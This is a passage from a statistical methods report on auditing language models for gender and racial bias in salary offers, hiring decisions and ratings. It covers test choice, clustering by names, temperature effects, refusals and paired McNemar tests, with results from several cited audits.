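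The simplest way to detect rare extreme offers is to count them. If 60 of 3,000 women and no men receive offers below some limit, a chi-square test on the two counts gives a statistic of about 61 and a p-value below one in a trillion. With ten equal bins, power falls to about 30 percent, because the 60 low offers share the bottom bin with more than 500 ordinary ones. The auditor has to choose the limit before seeing the answers, because searching for the limit that gives the largest difference would make the p-value invalid.

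### Mean, median and the probability of superiority

A claim that one group gets "higher" offers can mean that its mean offer is higher, that its median offer is higher, or that a random member of the group is more likely than not to get a higher offer than a random member of the other group. The t-test addresses the mean, and *Mood's median test*, which is the chi-square test with two bins, addresses the median. The rank-sum test addresses the probability that one random member gets a higher offer than the other, called the probability of superiority.

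Geiger and colleagues showed that medians are unreliable when salaries are round figures. Suppose a model gives 3,000 answers per group and always offers either 100,000 or 110,000 dollars. If it offers the higher figure to 30 percent of men and 26 percent of women, both medians are 100,000 dollars, even though the means differ by 400 dollars and the rank-sum test gives strong evidence of bias (p is about 0.0006). If the shares are 51 and 49 percent, the medians differ by 10,000 dollars, even though the means differ by only 200 dollars and the evidence is weak (p = 0.12).

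In *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B to recommend salaries for candidates in 28 occupations. They combined 320 first names with 20 biographies per occupation, stripped of signs of gender. The median salaries were almost identical for women's and men's names, so they used means to compare the models' pay gaps with those in American labour statistics. Where the means differed significantly within an occupation, women's names nearly always got lower salaries. The average size of these significant gaps was 0.73 percent for GPT-3.5 and 1.17 percent for Llama 3.

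More recent models show equal medians too. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had four models invent more than 1.5 million workers in 41 occupations, each with a gender and a salary. In the American comparison data, the typical occupation had a gap of 7,592 dollars in favour of men. The typical gap between the medians was zero in three of the models (GPT-4, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium) and 750 dollars in Gemini 2.5. Van der Linden and colleagues conclude that the models largely treat salary as a property of the occupation. That may well be right, but equal medians are weak evidence for it when salaries are round figures. Comparing the means would be a better check. The study also used invented workers rather than applicants, so it provides little evidence of how these models would treat a woman and a man with the same résumé.

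The opposite mismatch occurs when an audit shows means but tests something else. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) asked models what salary a user should request for a specialist job in Denver. The user mentioned being, for example, female, Hispanic or a refugee. The prompts covered five fields and two levels of seniority, with 30 answers for each combination. The team used the Mann-Whitney (rank-sum) test to compare pairs of personas within the categories of sex, ethnicity and migrant type.

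| Model | Significant pairs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 21 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 34 |
| Qwen 2.5 Plus | 30 |

If the personas had made no difference, about 20 of the 400 tests would have been significant, but 111 were. The team also combined the attributes with the highest average salaries into one persona, a "male Asian expatriate", and those with the lowest into another, a "female Hispanic refugee". The two differed significantly in 35 of 40 comparisons. This is strong evidence that the personas changed the advice.

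Each significant pair is harder to interpret because the charts show means and standard deviations, while the asterisks come from rank tests. Sorokovikova and colleagues describe a significant result as one sample dominating another, but the test supports only the weaker claim that answers from one persona tend to be higher. That persona could, in principle, still have the lower mean. The other 289 pairs are not good evidence of equal treatment either, because with 30 answers per persona, the rank-sum test reaches 80 percent power only for shifts of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more.

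### Equal distributions, unstable individuals

A model can also give two groups identical score distributions even when changing the name on a résumé changes every score. Suppose it rates 100 résumés, each once under the name Emily and once under the name Jacob. Half get an 8 as Emily and a 6 as Jacob, and the other half get the reverse. Each name ends up with fifty 6s and fifty 8s, so the means, medians and spreads are equal, and $D$ and chi-square are both zero.

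No test that compares two separate distributions can detect this, however many answers the auditor collects. Such a test receives one list of ratings for Emily and one for Jacob, and reordering either list doesn't change the result, so the test can't take into account which ratings belong to the same résumé. The auditor has to analyse matched pairs instead. Because the average difference within pairs is zero in this example, the auditor also has to look at the size of the changes and ignore their direction.

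*Bias in the Tails* provides a realistic case, an audit of résumé summaries written by four language models from 2024. Nghiem and colleagues built 1,073 artificial résumés for 232 job titles, using the US Labor Department's descriptions of work tasks, and matched them to real job advertisements. Each résumé appeared under eight names, one for each combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. The models were told to summarise every version in three factual sentences and a fourth explaining how well the applicant fitted the job. The summaries referred to "the applicant" and almost never revealed the name.

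Two models then acted as hiring managers and rated the applicants' overall fit from 1 to 10, based on the original résumé, only the evaluative sentence, or the whole summary. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's ratings, with summaries written by Gemma 2 9B, for 5,000 sets of eight versions that differed only in the name.

| What GPT-4o-mini read | Mean fit, lowest and highest group | Sets with scores 2 or more points apart | Pairs of names with only one scoring 6 or more |
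|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé | 5.50 and 5.66 | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| Evaluative sentence | 6.28 and 6.32 | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| Whole summary | 6.95 and 6.97 | 5.9% | 4.4% |

Nghiem and colleagues compared the eight groups with the *Kruskal-Wallis test*, which extends the rank-sum test to more than two groups. Fit scores differed clearly between groups when GPT-4o-mini read the résumés, with Black and Hispanic women scoring highest and White men lowest. When GPT-4o-mini read only the evaluative sentence, the p-value for fit was about 0.31. The judges also rated competence and agency (the applicant's capacity for initiative), which makes six tests for each model that wrote summaries. None of the six was significant for GPT-4o-mini's sentences. Five were significant for Gemma's, but group accounted for at most 0.03 percent of the variation in those scores.

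An audit based on group tests would therefore find little or nothing wrong with the evaluative sentences, even though they produced the most disagreement within sets. In one set out of seven, changing the name moved the fit score by at least two points, but no group consistently gained or lost.

It is less clear how much of this is due to the names, because a model's answer can also change from one run to the next. To measure that noise, the team produced every summary twice with different *seeds*, the numbers that control the software's random choices. The two runs could differ even though the team set the temperature to zero. They scored the wording of the evaluative sentence for subjectivity and for how strongly it portrayed the applicant as taking initiative. They counted a change as large if it exceeded 95 percent of the changes between two runs with the same name.

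For Gemma, changing the name caused large changes in wording up to twice as often as changing the seed did. The ratio reached about 1.8 for Llama 3.1 8B and was never much above 1 for GPT-4o-mini. The two changes mostly affected the same cases. Changing the seed had a large effect in 72 to 88 percent of the cases where changing the name did, compared with the roughly 20 percent expected if the effects were unrelated.

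This comparison covers the wording but not the fit scores. If GPT-4o-mini had read eight summaries written under the same name, their scores would have varied too. The study doesn't report by how much, but one of its results suggests the variation could be large. Names had hardly any effect on GPT-4o-mini's wording beyond the usual noise, yet the fit scores for its evaluative sentences were 2 or more points apart in 13.7 percent of sets, almost the same as the 14.0 percent for Gemma's. Much of the disagreement may therefore reflect general unreliability rather than a response to names. That is still a problem for applicants, but it needs a different remedy. An auditor can tell the two apart by repeating each query under the same name and checking whether a new name changes the score more than a repeat does.

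### Power on the same hard cases

The table compares the tests on invented audits with independent answers. Each group has 200 answers in the spread example and 3,000 in the others.

| Difference between the groups | Rank-sum | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Chi-square | Anderson-Darling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every offer lower by 0.075 standard deviations | 81% | 70% | 45% (ten bins) | 80% |
| Same centre, standard deviation 1.5 times as large | about 5%, as by chance | just over half | 94% (ten bins) | 95% |
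| 2 percent of one group offered far less than anyone else | 27% | 21% | 30% (ten bins), near 100% if a bin set in advance isolates them | 68% |
| Equal medians, with 30 and 26 percent getting the higher of two salaries | 93% | 66%, or 93% with shuffled labels | 93% (two bins) | 93% with shuffled labels |
| Identical distributions, but individual scores change with the name | cannot detect | cannot detect | cannot detect | cannot detect |

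## Repeated queries and the number of independent observations

The power figures in the last table assume all answers are independent. Real audits get thousands of answers by reusing a small number of names and résumés. In one comparison by Gerszberg and colleagues, the 3,000 answers per gender come from 25 names and 120 résumés.

### Three ways to repeat a query

Suppose an auditor asks a model once whether it would hire Emily, given a particular résumé. The auditor can get more answers by sending the same prompt again, putting Emily's name on other résumés, or sending the same résumé under other names.

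Sending the same prompt a thousand times would measure, to within about 3 percentage points, how often the model says yes to Emily with that résumé. It would not show how the model treats Hannah, or Emily with a different résumé. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, accepts that fresh calls with the same prompt and settings may be independent draws from the model's possible answers to that prompt, but warns against treating them like answers from different people.

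Putting the names Emily and Jacob on a thousand résumés shows how the model treats those two names across applicants of that kind. The result may not hold for other women's and men's names, because Emily and Jacob differ in more than gender. Sending one résumé under a thousand names shows whether women's names generally do better than men's, but only for that candidate, since a model may favour women for a nursing job and men for a construction job.

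Most audits combine these kinds of repetition. If an auditor uses $K$ names per gender, sends each of $R$ résumés under every name and makes $n$ calls per prompt, the standard error of the average pay gap is roughly

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_N^2}{K} + \frac{\tau^2}{R} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{KRn}}.$$

Here $\sigma_N$ is how much average offers vary between names of the same gender, $\tau$ is how much the gender gap varies between résumés, and $\sigma$ is how much the answers to a single prompt vary. The table shows the result for an invented model in which these are 700, 1,000 and 5,000 dollars.

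| Design | Answers per gender | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 25 names per gender, 120 résumés, one call each | 3,000 | $253 |
| The same, with 100 calls each | 300,000 | $218 |
| 25 names per gender, 480 résumés, one call each | 12,000 | $213 |
| 100 names per gender, 120 résumés, one call each | 12,000 | $149 |

Sending every prompt 100 times, as Salinas and colleagues did, reduces the standard error here by only 14 percent. Using four times as many names reduces it by 41 percent with a small fraction of the queries. An auditor can drop the first term under the square root if the conclusion only needs to cover these 50 names, and the second if it only needs to cover these 120 résumés.

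Repeating the identical prompt is more useful for studying individual cases, such as whether a new name changes one applicant's score more than a rerun does. The number of repeats needed depends on how much the prompts differ. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) measured this for models that recommend brands, using a reliability score that gives the share of variance due to real differences between prompts. With 250 distinct questions, reliability was 0.84 after one run per question and 0.96 after five. With five wordings of one question about gifts, reliability was only 0.27 after five runs, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.52.

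A résumé sent under different names is more like the gift question, because the prompts are almost identical. Żatuchin recommends running a pilot to estimate the variance within prompts and the variance between them. Dividing the first by the second and multiplying by four gives the number of runs per prompt needed for a reliability of 0.80. An earlier version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of runs, but Żatuchin withdrew them because they were based on synthetic data. Żatuchin's company sells a product that includes the protocol.

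### Repeats at temperature 0

At temperature 0, repeating a prompt adds almost no information. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) had twenty models choose between two options in 225 scenarios about cultural values, and ran each scenario 30 or 50 times. For a typical model, about 99.5 percent of the repeats agreed. Each model gave between 6,338 and 11,200 usable answers, but these contained only as much information as 214 to 296 independent answers, or roughly one per scenario.

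The answers still weren't perfectly repeatable. Repeated answers from Sonar Pro, the least consistent model, matched 91.7 percent of the time. Didenko and colleagues attribute such variation to the way servers process requests in batches, which can slightly alter the model's calculations. If two possible next words have almost equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer may then differ. They cite a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. Software that removed the effect of batching made all 1,000 identical.

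Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make an audit more precise. Suppose a model's probability of hiring is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across résumés, so that the variance of these probabilities is 1/12. At temperature 0, the model always answers yes when the probability is above one half and no when it is below, which raises the variance to 1/4. A single answer per résumé at temperature 1 also has a variance of 1/4, but averaging repeated answers for each résumé brings it down towards 1/12. Didenko and colleagues cite the same two variances from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise.

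Setting the temperature to 0 can change the gap the auditor is trying to measure. If a model hires Emily 55 percent of the time and Jacob 45 percent at a higher temperature, it always hires Emily and never hires Jacob at temperature 0. If the rates are 90 and 60 percent, it always hires both at temperature 0, and the gap disappears. An auditor should therefore use the same temperature as the employer.

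In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) recorded the probability of each permitted answer instead of sampling answers, much as Girrbach and colleagues did for ratings. This removes the randomness of sampling but does not remove the variation between names or between résumés.

### Pseudoreplication and the design effect

*Pseudoreplication* means treating repeated measurements of one thing as measurements of separate things. To avoid it, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes a single response from the *experimental unit*, the smallest thing that the researcher independently samples or manipulates. In an audit with gendered names, that unit is the name. The auditor decides once that Emily stands for women, and all 120 answers about Emily rely on that one decision.

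The *intraclass correlation*, $\rho$, measures how similar the answers within a cluster are. It is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, so it is 0 if a name has no influence of its own and 1 if all answers about the same name are identical. If answers have variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $m$ answers from one cluster has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1 + (m-1)\rho\right].$$

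The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*, which comes from survey research. Dividing the number of answers by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent answers that would be equally informative.

Even a low correlation matters when clusters are large. With 25 names, 120 answers per name and a correlation of 0.02 between answers for the same name, the design effect is 1 + 119 × 0.02 = 3.38, so the 3,000 answers are equivalent to about 888 independent ones. Adding more résumés for the same 25 names can't raise this above 25 / 0.02 = 1,250. Spreading the 3,000 answers over 150 names, with 20 answers each, would make them equivalent to about 2,170.

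Suppose an auditor splits 50 women's names at random into two lists of 25, sends each name with 120 résumés, and compares the lists' average salary offers. With a correlation of 0.02 between answers for the same name, a test that treats all answers as independent will give a false positive in about 29 percent of such audits. With a correlation of 0.1, it will do so in nearly 60 percent.

### The pay result with 25 names per gender

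In the running example, the smallest p-value for pay with gendered names and the plain wording was $1.06\times10^{-9}$, which corresponds to a $D$ of 0.084, for the model labelled Llama 2 70B. Gerszberg and colleagues don't report how strongly offers to the same name are correlated, so the table gives p-values for several assumed correlations, calculated by putting the effective sample size into the Kolmogorov-Smirnov formula. These are rough approximations, not results from the audit.

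| Correlation within names | Design effect | Effective answers per gender | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | $10^{-9}$ |
| 0.01 | 2.19 | 1,370 | 0.0001 |
| 0.02 | 3.38 | 888 | 0.004 |
| 0.05 | 6.95 | 432 | 0.09 |
| 0.10 | 12.9 | 233 | 0.38 |

The result stops being significant at a correlation of about 0.04. Small differences between names are enough to produce this correlation. If offers for the same résumé have a standard deviation of 5,000 dollars, a correlation of 0.04 means that the average offer for a name typically differs from the average for its gender by only 1,000 dollars.

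But the approximation is probably too pessimistic. It inflates the uncertainty about every part of the distribution equally, whereas a name may shift all of its offers slightly up or down. It also uses the correlation between salaries, while $D$ depends on how correlated offers are in falling below a given amount, and that correlation is usually lower. If the gap is 0.21 standard deviations, as estimated earlier for bell-shaped offers, a t-test on the 25 name averages per gender would give a p-value below 0.0001 at a correlation of 0.02 and about 0.03 at a correlation of 0.1.

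The pronoun results also suggest that the pay gap is real. The same 25 neutral names appeared with every pronoun, so the effect of a particular name couldn't favour one gender. For this model, the p-value for women's pay against men's was even smaller with pronouns, at $3\times10^{-19}$.

### Names as a sample

An auditor could object that the 25 names aren't a random sample, so a clustered analysis has no wider population to apply to. Gerszberg and colleagues chose the most popular names because they expected the models to recognise them. If the conclusion covers only those 50 names, the differences between them are part of the result and need no correction.

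But that is a much weaker conclusion than most auditors want. It would mean that one list of names gets higher offers than another, which is also likely to be true of two lists of women's names. To attribute the difference to gender, the auditor has to show that it is larger than the differences that arise between names for other reasons. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Abadie and others showing that the need to adjust for clusters depends on how the researcher sampled the data and assigned the treatment, and not just on whether answers are correlated. In a name audit, the auditor assigns gender by name, which is a good reason to treat names as clusters even if nobody drew them at random.

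Other audits have chosen names differently. Gao and colleagues drew theirs at random from the lists used in two earlier hiring experiments. Nghiem and colleagues used 320 first names from voter files in six Southern states and from mortgage data. They kept names that weren't too rare and where at least 90 percent of people with the name belonged to one racial group. A longer list reduces the influence of any one name, but the conclusions still apply best to racially distinctive, fairly common American names.

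Observations may be clustered by job posting as well as by name. Gao and colleagues' audit of racial bias had 24,024 pairs of applications, four for each of 6,006 job postings. With four pairs per posting, the design effect from postings can't exceed 4, so clustering by posting alone would leave the equivalent of at least 6,006 independent pairs. This limit doesn't apply to clustering by name, because each name recurs across many postings.

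### How much clustering matters in practice

In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in eight versions of Google's Gemini. Keough sent 350 prompts to each version under three sets of instructions and collected 8,830 responses, about 25 per prompt. The correlation within prompts was 0.171, which gives a design effect of 5.15, so the responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones. Keough warns that the published confidence intervals are therefore roughly 2.3 times too narrow.

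The main finding held when Keough compared three generations of Gemini on the same 350 prompts with the prompt as the unit of analysis (p ≈ $10^{-53}$). This correction mattered little because each prompt went to every generation, so differences between prompts largely cancelled out. It would matter more for a claim about the average level of sycophancy, which depends on which prompts the auditor wrote.

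Elbouanani and colleagues built a far larger data set by inserting the names of politicians, countries and companies into otherwise identical sentences. They collected 1.9 billion data points from sixteen models, including nearly 800,000 for each politician. Treating this many data points as independent would make almost any difference significant. Before testing, they instead averaged the results for each politician, country or company into one score, which left at most 984 politicians, 228 countries and 1,200 companies to compare.

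That removes most of the problem, but the observations may still be clustered at a higher level. The 113 far-right politicians, for example, came from 42 parties. If a model responds mainly to the party, its responses to politicians from the same party aren't independent, and the party would be a better unit for comparing the left with the right.

### Testing names instead of answers

The simplest remedy in a name audit is to calculate one average per name and compare the 25 women's averages with the 25 men's in a t-test. The test measures how much names of the same gender differ, so the auditor doesn't have to estimate a correlation. Averaging works for salaries, hiring rates and ratings. Lin notes that it is mathematically equivalent to more complex models when clusters are the same size. However, averaging hides changes in the shape of a distribution, because a name with widely scattered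 offers can have the same average as a name with nearly constant ones.

To test for a change in shape, the auditor can shuffle the labels "woman" and "man" among the names, keeping all 120 answers about Emily together, and recalculate $D$ or any other statistic after each shuffle. There are about 126 trillion ways to split 50 names into two groups of 25, but a random selection of 10,000 is enough. With three names per gender there are only 20 ways, so a two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.10. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least four names per gender.

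For yes-or-no answers, the *Rao-Scott correction* divides the chi-square statistic by an estimate of the design effect. In the earlier invented audit with hiring rates of 50 and 47 percent, a design effect of 3.38 would reduce chi-square from 5.40 to 1.60 and raise the p-value from 0.02 to 0.21. The same design effect would raise the p-value for GPT-3.5's hiring decisions on gendered names from 0.012 to 0.17. With the diversity, equity and inclusion statement, the p-value would rise from $3\times10^{-21}$ to about $3\times10^{-7}$, which is still very strong evidence of a difference. These figures ignore the fact that both genders share résumés, and accounting for that would lower the p-values.

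*Clustered rank tests* do the same for ratings. One version averages the shares used in the Brunner-Munzel test by name and calculates the standard error from the variation between names. The estimated probability of superiority doesn't change, but its confidence interval usually widens.

An auditor who wants a confidence interval for some other quantity can use the *cluster bootstrap*. The auditor draws 25 women's names and 25 men's names at random, with replacement, keeps all the answers that belong to each name drawn, and recalculates the quantity. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the recalculated values form the interval.

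*Mixed-effects regression* can handle names and résumés together. A basic version for the rating or salary $y$ that name $i$ receives with résumé $j$ is

$$y_{ij} = \alpha + \beta x_i + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $x_i$ is 1 for a woman's name and 0 for a man's, and $\beta$ is the gender gap. The terms $u_i$ and $v_j$ allow for names and résumés that tend to get high or low answers, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever remains. If the gender gap may differ between résumés, the auditor should add a term for that too. Otherwise the standard error will be too small for conclusions about other résumés.

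Regression is most useful when some names have more answers than others, or when the auditor wants to include prompt wordings or job types. It also has versions for yes-or-no and ordinal answers. According to Żatuchin, *NIST AI 800-3*, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology report on evaluating AI systems, recommends this family of models and the use of simulations to calculate power. For a balanced audit like the running example, averages per name are easier to check and should give nearly the same result for the gender gap.

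### When there are few clusters

All of these methods must estimate how much clusters differ, which is hard when there are few clusters. The cluster bootstrap's interval is about 5 percent too narrow with 25 names per gender and about a quarter too narrow with five. Lin suggests using it as a check, not as the standard remedy for having few clusters.

*Clustered standard errors*, which Miller recommends for tests of language models, have a similar weakness. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the formula as

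$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_t\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}(y_{i,t}-\bar{y})(y_{j,t}-\bar{y}),$$

where $y_{i,t}$ is answer $i$ in cluster $t$, $\bar y$ is the overall average and $N$ is the number of answers. The added sum is positive if answers from the same cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average. In simulations with small data sets, Bowyer and colleagues found that neither the ordinary nor the clustered formula gave intervals with the promised coverage. They recommend Bayesian methods, which combine the data with explicit assumptions about the likely values.

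"Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints" argues against the usual formulas for small samples. An audit with 3,000 answers but only 50 names falls below that threshold, because the names are the independent observations. A t-test on name averages is still reasonable, because each average covers many answers and the test allows for uncertainty in the estimated variance. The test would be much riskier with five names per gender and a hiring rate near 100 percent.

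There is no agreed minimum number of clusters. Didenko and colleagues cite a guideline of about 50 for clustered standard errors. They also cite false positive rates of 8 to 12 percent, rather than the intended 5 percent, with 11 to 20 clusters. Lin suggests about 20 clusters for mixed-effects models but says the number depends on the correlation and on how evenly the answers are spread. With fewer than five clusters, Lin would treat the results as describing only those clusters.

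The same limit applies to claims about language models in general. An average over the seven models in the running example describes only those seven, however many answers each one gives. Three of them are sizes of Llama 2, and models from one family may well behave alike. Didenko and colleagues found that even two models with different names, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, gave identical sets of answers in all 214 scenarios where both gave usable ones, so their twenty models were effectively nineteen.

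### Refusals and queries asked again

Gerszberg and colleagues repeated queries until the model gave a usable reply. This doesn't make the answers dependent on one another at temperature 1, but it means the final data show only how the model answers when it gives a usable reply.

Suppose a model says yes to hiring 60 percent of women and 60 percent of men on the first try. It says no to 20 percent of women and refuses to answer for 20 percent, while it says no to 30 percent of men and refuses to answer for 10 percent. If the auditor asks again after each refusal, the hiring rate becomes 75 percent for women and 67 percent for men. These are the right rates to compare if employers also ask again. If employers discard an application after a refusal, women and men have the same chance of being hired.

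Didenko and colleagues left out unusable replies instead of asking again. In English these were 1.8 percent of the total, mostly blank or unreadable text, and only 51 were explicit refusals. The losses were uneven, with four models having between 5 and 11 scenarios with no usable answer. As a check, the team repeated the analysis, replacing each missing answer with the most common answer to that scenario.

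In a more extreme case, Keough tried to have GPT-5 check 408 of the audit's scores, but 193 of the requests failed because of technical errors. Every request failed in four of the seven prompt categories, while all 135 succeeded in the category where users demanded praise. GPT-5 agreed with the original verdict in 94 percent of the successful cases, but Keough set the result aside because those cases were unrepresentative.

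An auditor can avoid most of these problems by saving the first reply to every query and treating "no usable answer" as a separate outcome. A chi-square test corrected for clustering can then show whether refusals depend on gender. The auditor can also calculate how much the missing replies could change the result. If 2 percent of first replies are unusable in each group and counting them as rejections gives a hiring gap of 3 points, the gap could be anywhere from 1 to 5 points, depending on what those replies would have been.

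Rerunning queries can also give some of them too much weight. Keough's data include 433 extra responses, apparently from rerunning failed batches, and 87 combinations of prompt, model and instructions appear five times. Counting each combination once changed the results only slightly. For example, the rise in sycophancy between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 was 0.78 points on a five-point scale instead of 0.74.

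### Model changes during collection

A model may also change during an audit. Lin cites research showing that GPT-4's performance on several tasks changed substantially between its March and June 2023 versions, and warns that providers sometimes update models without notice. If an auditor sends all the women's names first and all the men's names a week later, an update in between could look like gender bias, and more queries would make that false result more statistically significant.

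Sending the queries in random order prevents this, because an update then affects both groups about equally. Gerszberg and colleagues had some protection regardless of query order, because they ran the Llama and Mistral models on their own computers, where nobody else could change them, and requested specific versions of the OpenAI and Google models. Żatuchin warns that even a fixed version can behave differently if the provider changes the surrounding software, and recommends comparing the earlier and later answers to each prompt.

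The auditor also has to keep track of any model that scores the answers. Keough used Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview as the judge, but the software would switch permanently to Gemini 2.5 Pro if the first model's quota ran out, and another script named a third model. Nobody recorded which model scored which response. Keough looked for a sudden change in how often the judge's repeated votes agreed and found none, but describes this as weak evidence. Recording the model version and time of every call would have shown which model scored each response.

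## Paired tests when the same application carries two names

Treating many answers about one name as independent usually makes p-values too small. In a name-swap audit, p-values can also be too large, because each résumé goes to the model under both groups' names and a test for independent groups ignores that pairing.

### Why answers to the same résumé move together

A strong résumé tends to get good answers under any name, even if the model draws each answer separately, because both answers depend on the same qualifications. Suppose a model's probability of hiring ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across résumés and doesn't depend on the name. Its answers to the same résumé under two names then have a correlation of one third at temperature 1 and are always the same at temperature 0.

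If $n$ résumés each get one answer per group, the answers have variance $\sigma^2$ and the two answers to a résumé have correlation $r$, then the variance of the average gap is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}(1-r).$$

A test for independent groups leaves out the factor $1-r$, so it overestimates the random variation. The table shows the actual false positive rate of such a test when its nominal rate is 5 percent, and its power to detect a gap that a paired test would detect 80 percent of the time.

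| Correlation | False positive rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 1.9% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 51% |
| 0.8 | 0.001% | 6% |

An auditor who uses an unpaired test on paired data will judge many biased models to be unbiased, even though the test has a low false positive rate. *The Wilcoxon Signed Rank Test (and why we drop the zeros)*, a McGill University lecture, gives an example with measurements before and after a treatment. The unpaired t-test gives a p-value of 0.427, while the paired test on the same data gives one below 0.001.

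Pairing only helps if both groups get the same applications. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five current models judge applications for jobs, loans and urgent medical care, using 12 basic profiles per field and 40 names on every profile. In a smaller check of the prompt's wording, their schedule accidentally assigned different job applications to Black and White names. Under the original wording, the applications with Black names had averaged 2.96 out of 5, and those with White names 3.39. One reworded prompt then seemed to lower scores for Black names by 0.32 points. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the groups on shared applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01 points.

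### McNemar's test for hiring decisions

For yes-or-no answers, the standard paired test is *McNemar's test*. It ignores every résumé that gets the same decision under both names and counts the rest. If $b$ résumés get a yes only under the first group's name and $c$ only under the second's, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

If both groups have the same chance of a yes, each changed decision is equally likely to go either way. The statistic measures how far the changed decisions are from an even split, and it has one degree of freedom.

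Gao and colleagues used this test in their audit of hiring decisions. The results below are for Google's Gemma-4-31B on the 24,024 pairs of Black and White names. The two larger numbers are approximate because the audit rounds the callback rate to 53 percent.

| | Black name: yes | Black name: no |
|---|---|---|
| White name: yes | about 12,500 | 193 |
| White name: no | 354 | about 11,000 |

The name changed the decision in 547 pairs, or 2.3 percent. A fair coin tossed 547 times would come up heads about 273 times, give or take 12, so a split of 193 to 354 is very unlikely to be chance. Chi-square is 47.4, or 46.8 with the *continuity correction* that Gao and colleagues applied, which subtracts 1 from the difference between $b$ and $c$ before squaring. The p-value is about $10^{-11}$.

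An ordinary chi-square test on the same callback rates would give a statistic of only about 2.2, with a p-value of 0.14. The difference of 0.67 percentage points is small compared with the variation expected between two separate sets of 24,024 applicants. But here the same applications carry both names, and the two answers have a correlation of about 0.95. With separate applicants, the auditor would need about 22 times as many to get evidence as strong as the paired test provides.

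McNemar's test needs more care when few decisions change. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, discuss a study of 21 children in which a lung condition appeared in seven after a stem cell transplant and disappeared in one. The plain test gives a p-value of 0.034. The exact test treats these eight changes as tosses of a fair coin and doubles the chance of at most one head, which gives 0.070. The *mid-p* version subtracts the chance of exactly one head, 0.031, from that result and gives 0.039.

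Fagerland and colleagues calculated false positive rates for these versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact and continuity-corrected tests averaged about 2 percent instead of the nominal 5, so they miss real differences more often than necessary. The mid-p test never exceeded 5 percent, and the plain test never exceeded 5.4. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test for any sample size. In an audit with hundreds of changed decisions, the choice of version makes little difference.

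### The reversal between older and newer models

Gao and colleagues based their audit on a field experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and built four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. They showed the model one candidate at a time and required a "yes" or "no" answer on whether to offer a phone interview.

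The table shows eight of the fourteen models. The unpaired values were calculated for this report from the audit's callback rates. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5 percent level.

| Model | Release | Yes only for White name | Yes only for Black name | Gap in points | McNemar | Unpaired chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | 2.12 for White names | 186 | 66 |
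| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 381 | 527 | 0.61 for Black names | 23 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.01 for Black names | 143 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 985 | 1,234 | 1.04 for Black names | 28 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 543 | 792 | 1.04 for Black names | 46 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | 0.14 for Black names | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | 193 | 354 | 0.67 for Black names | 47 | 2.2 |
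| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 511 | 895 | 1.60 for Black names | 104 | 13 |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by more than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found among human employers. Nine of the thirteen later models significantly favoured Black names, and the other four showed no significant gap. An unpaired test would have detected only four of those nine gaps. The direction of the gender gap also reversed.

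DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 had the same gap, but the evidence is stronger for Qwen because it changed fewer decisions overall, leaving less random variation to obscure the gap. At the other extreme, GPT-oss-120b gave callbacks to only 13 percent of candidates, and nearly half of those callbacks went to a candidate whose identical counterpart was rejected. McNemar's test found no significant difference because it detects a consistent preference rather than instability, and these changes split almost evenly, 1,382 to 1,421.

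The reversal between generations rests on a single 2023 model, GPT-3.5-turbo, so it may reflect that model more than 2023 models in general. The gaps in the later models are better supported because they appear in models from several companies.

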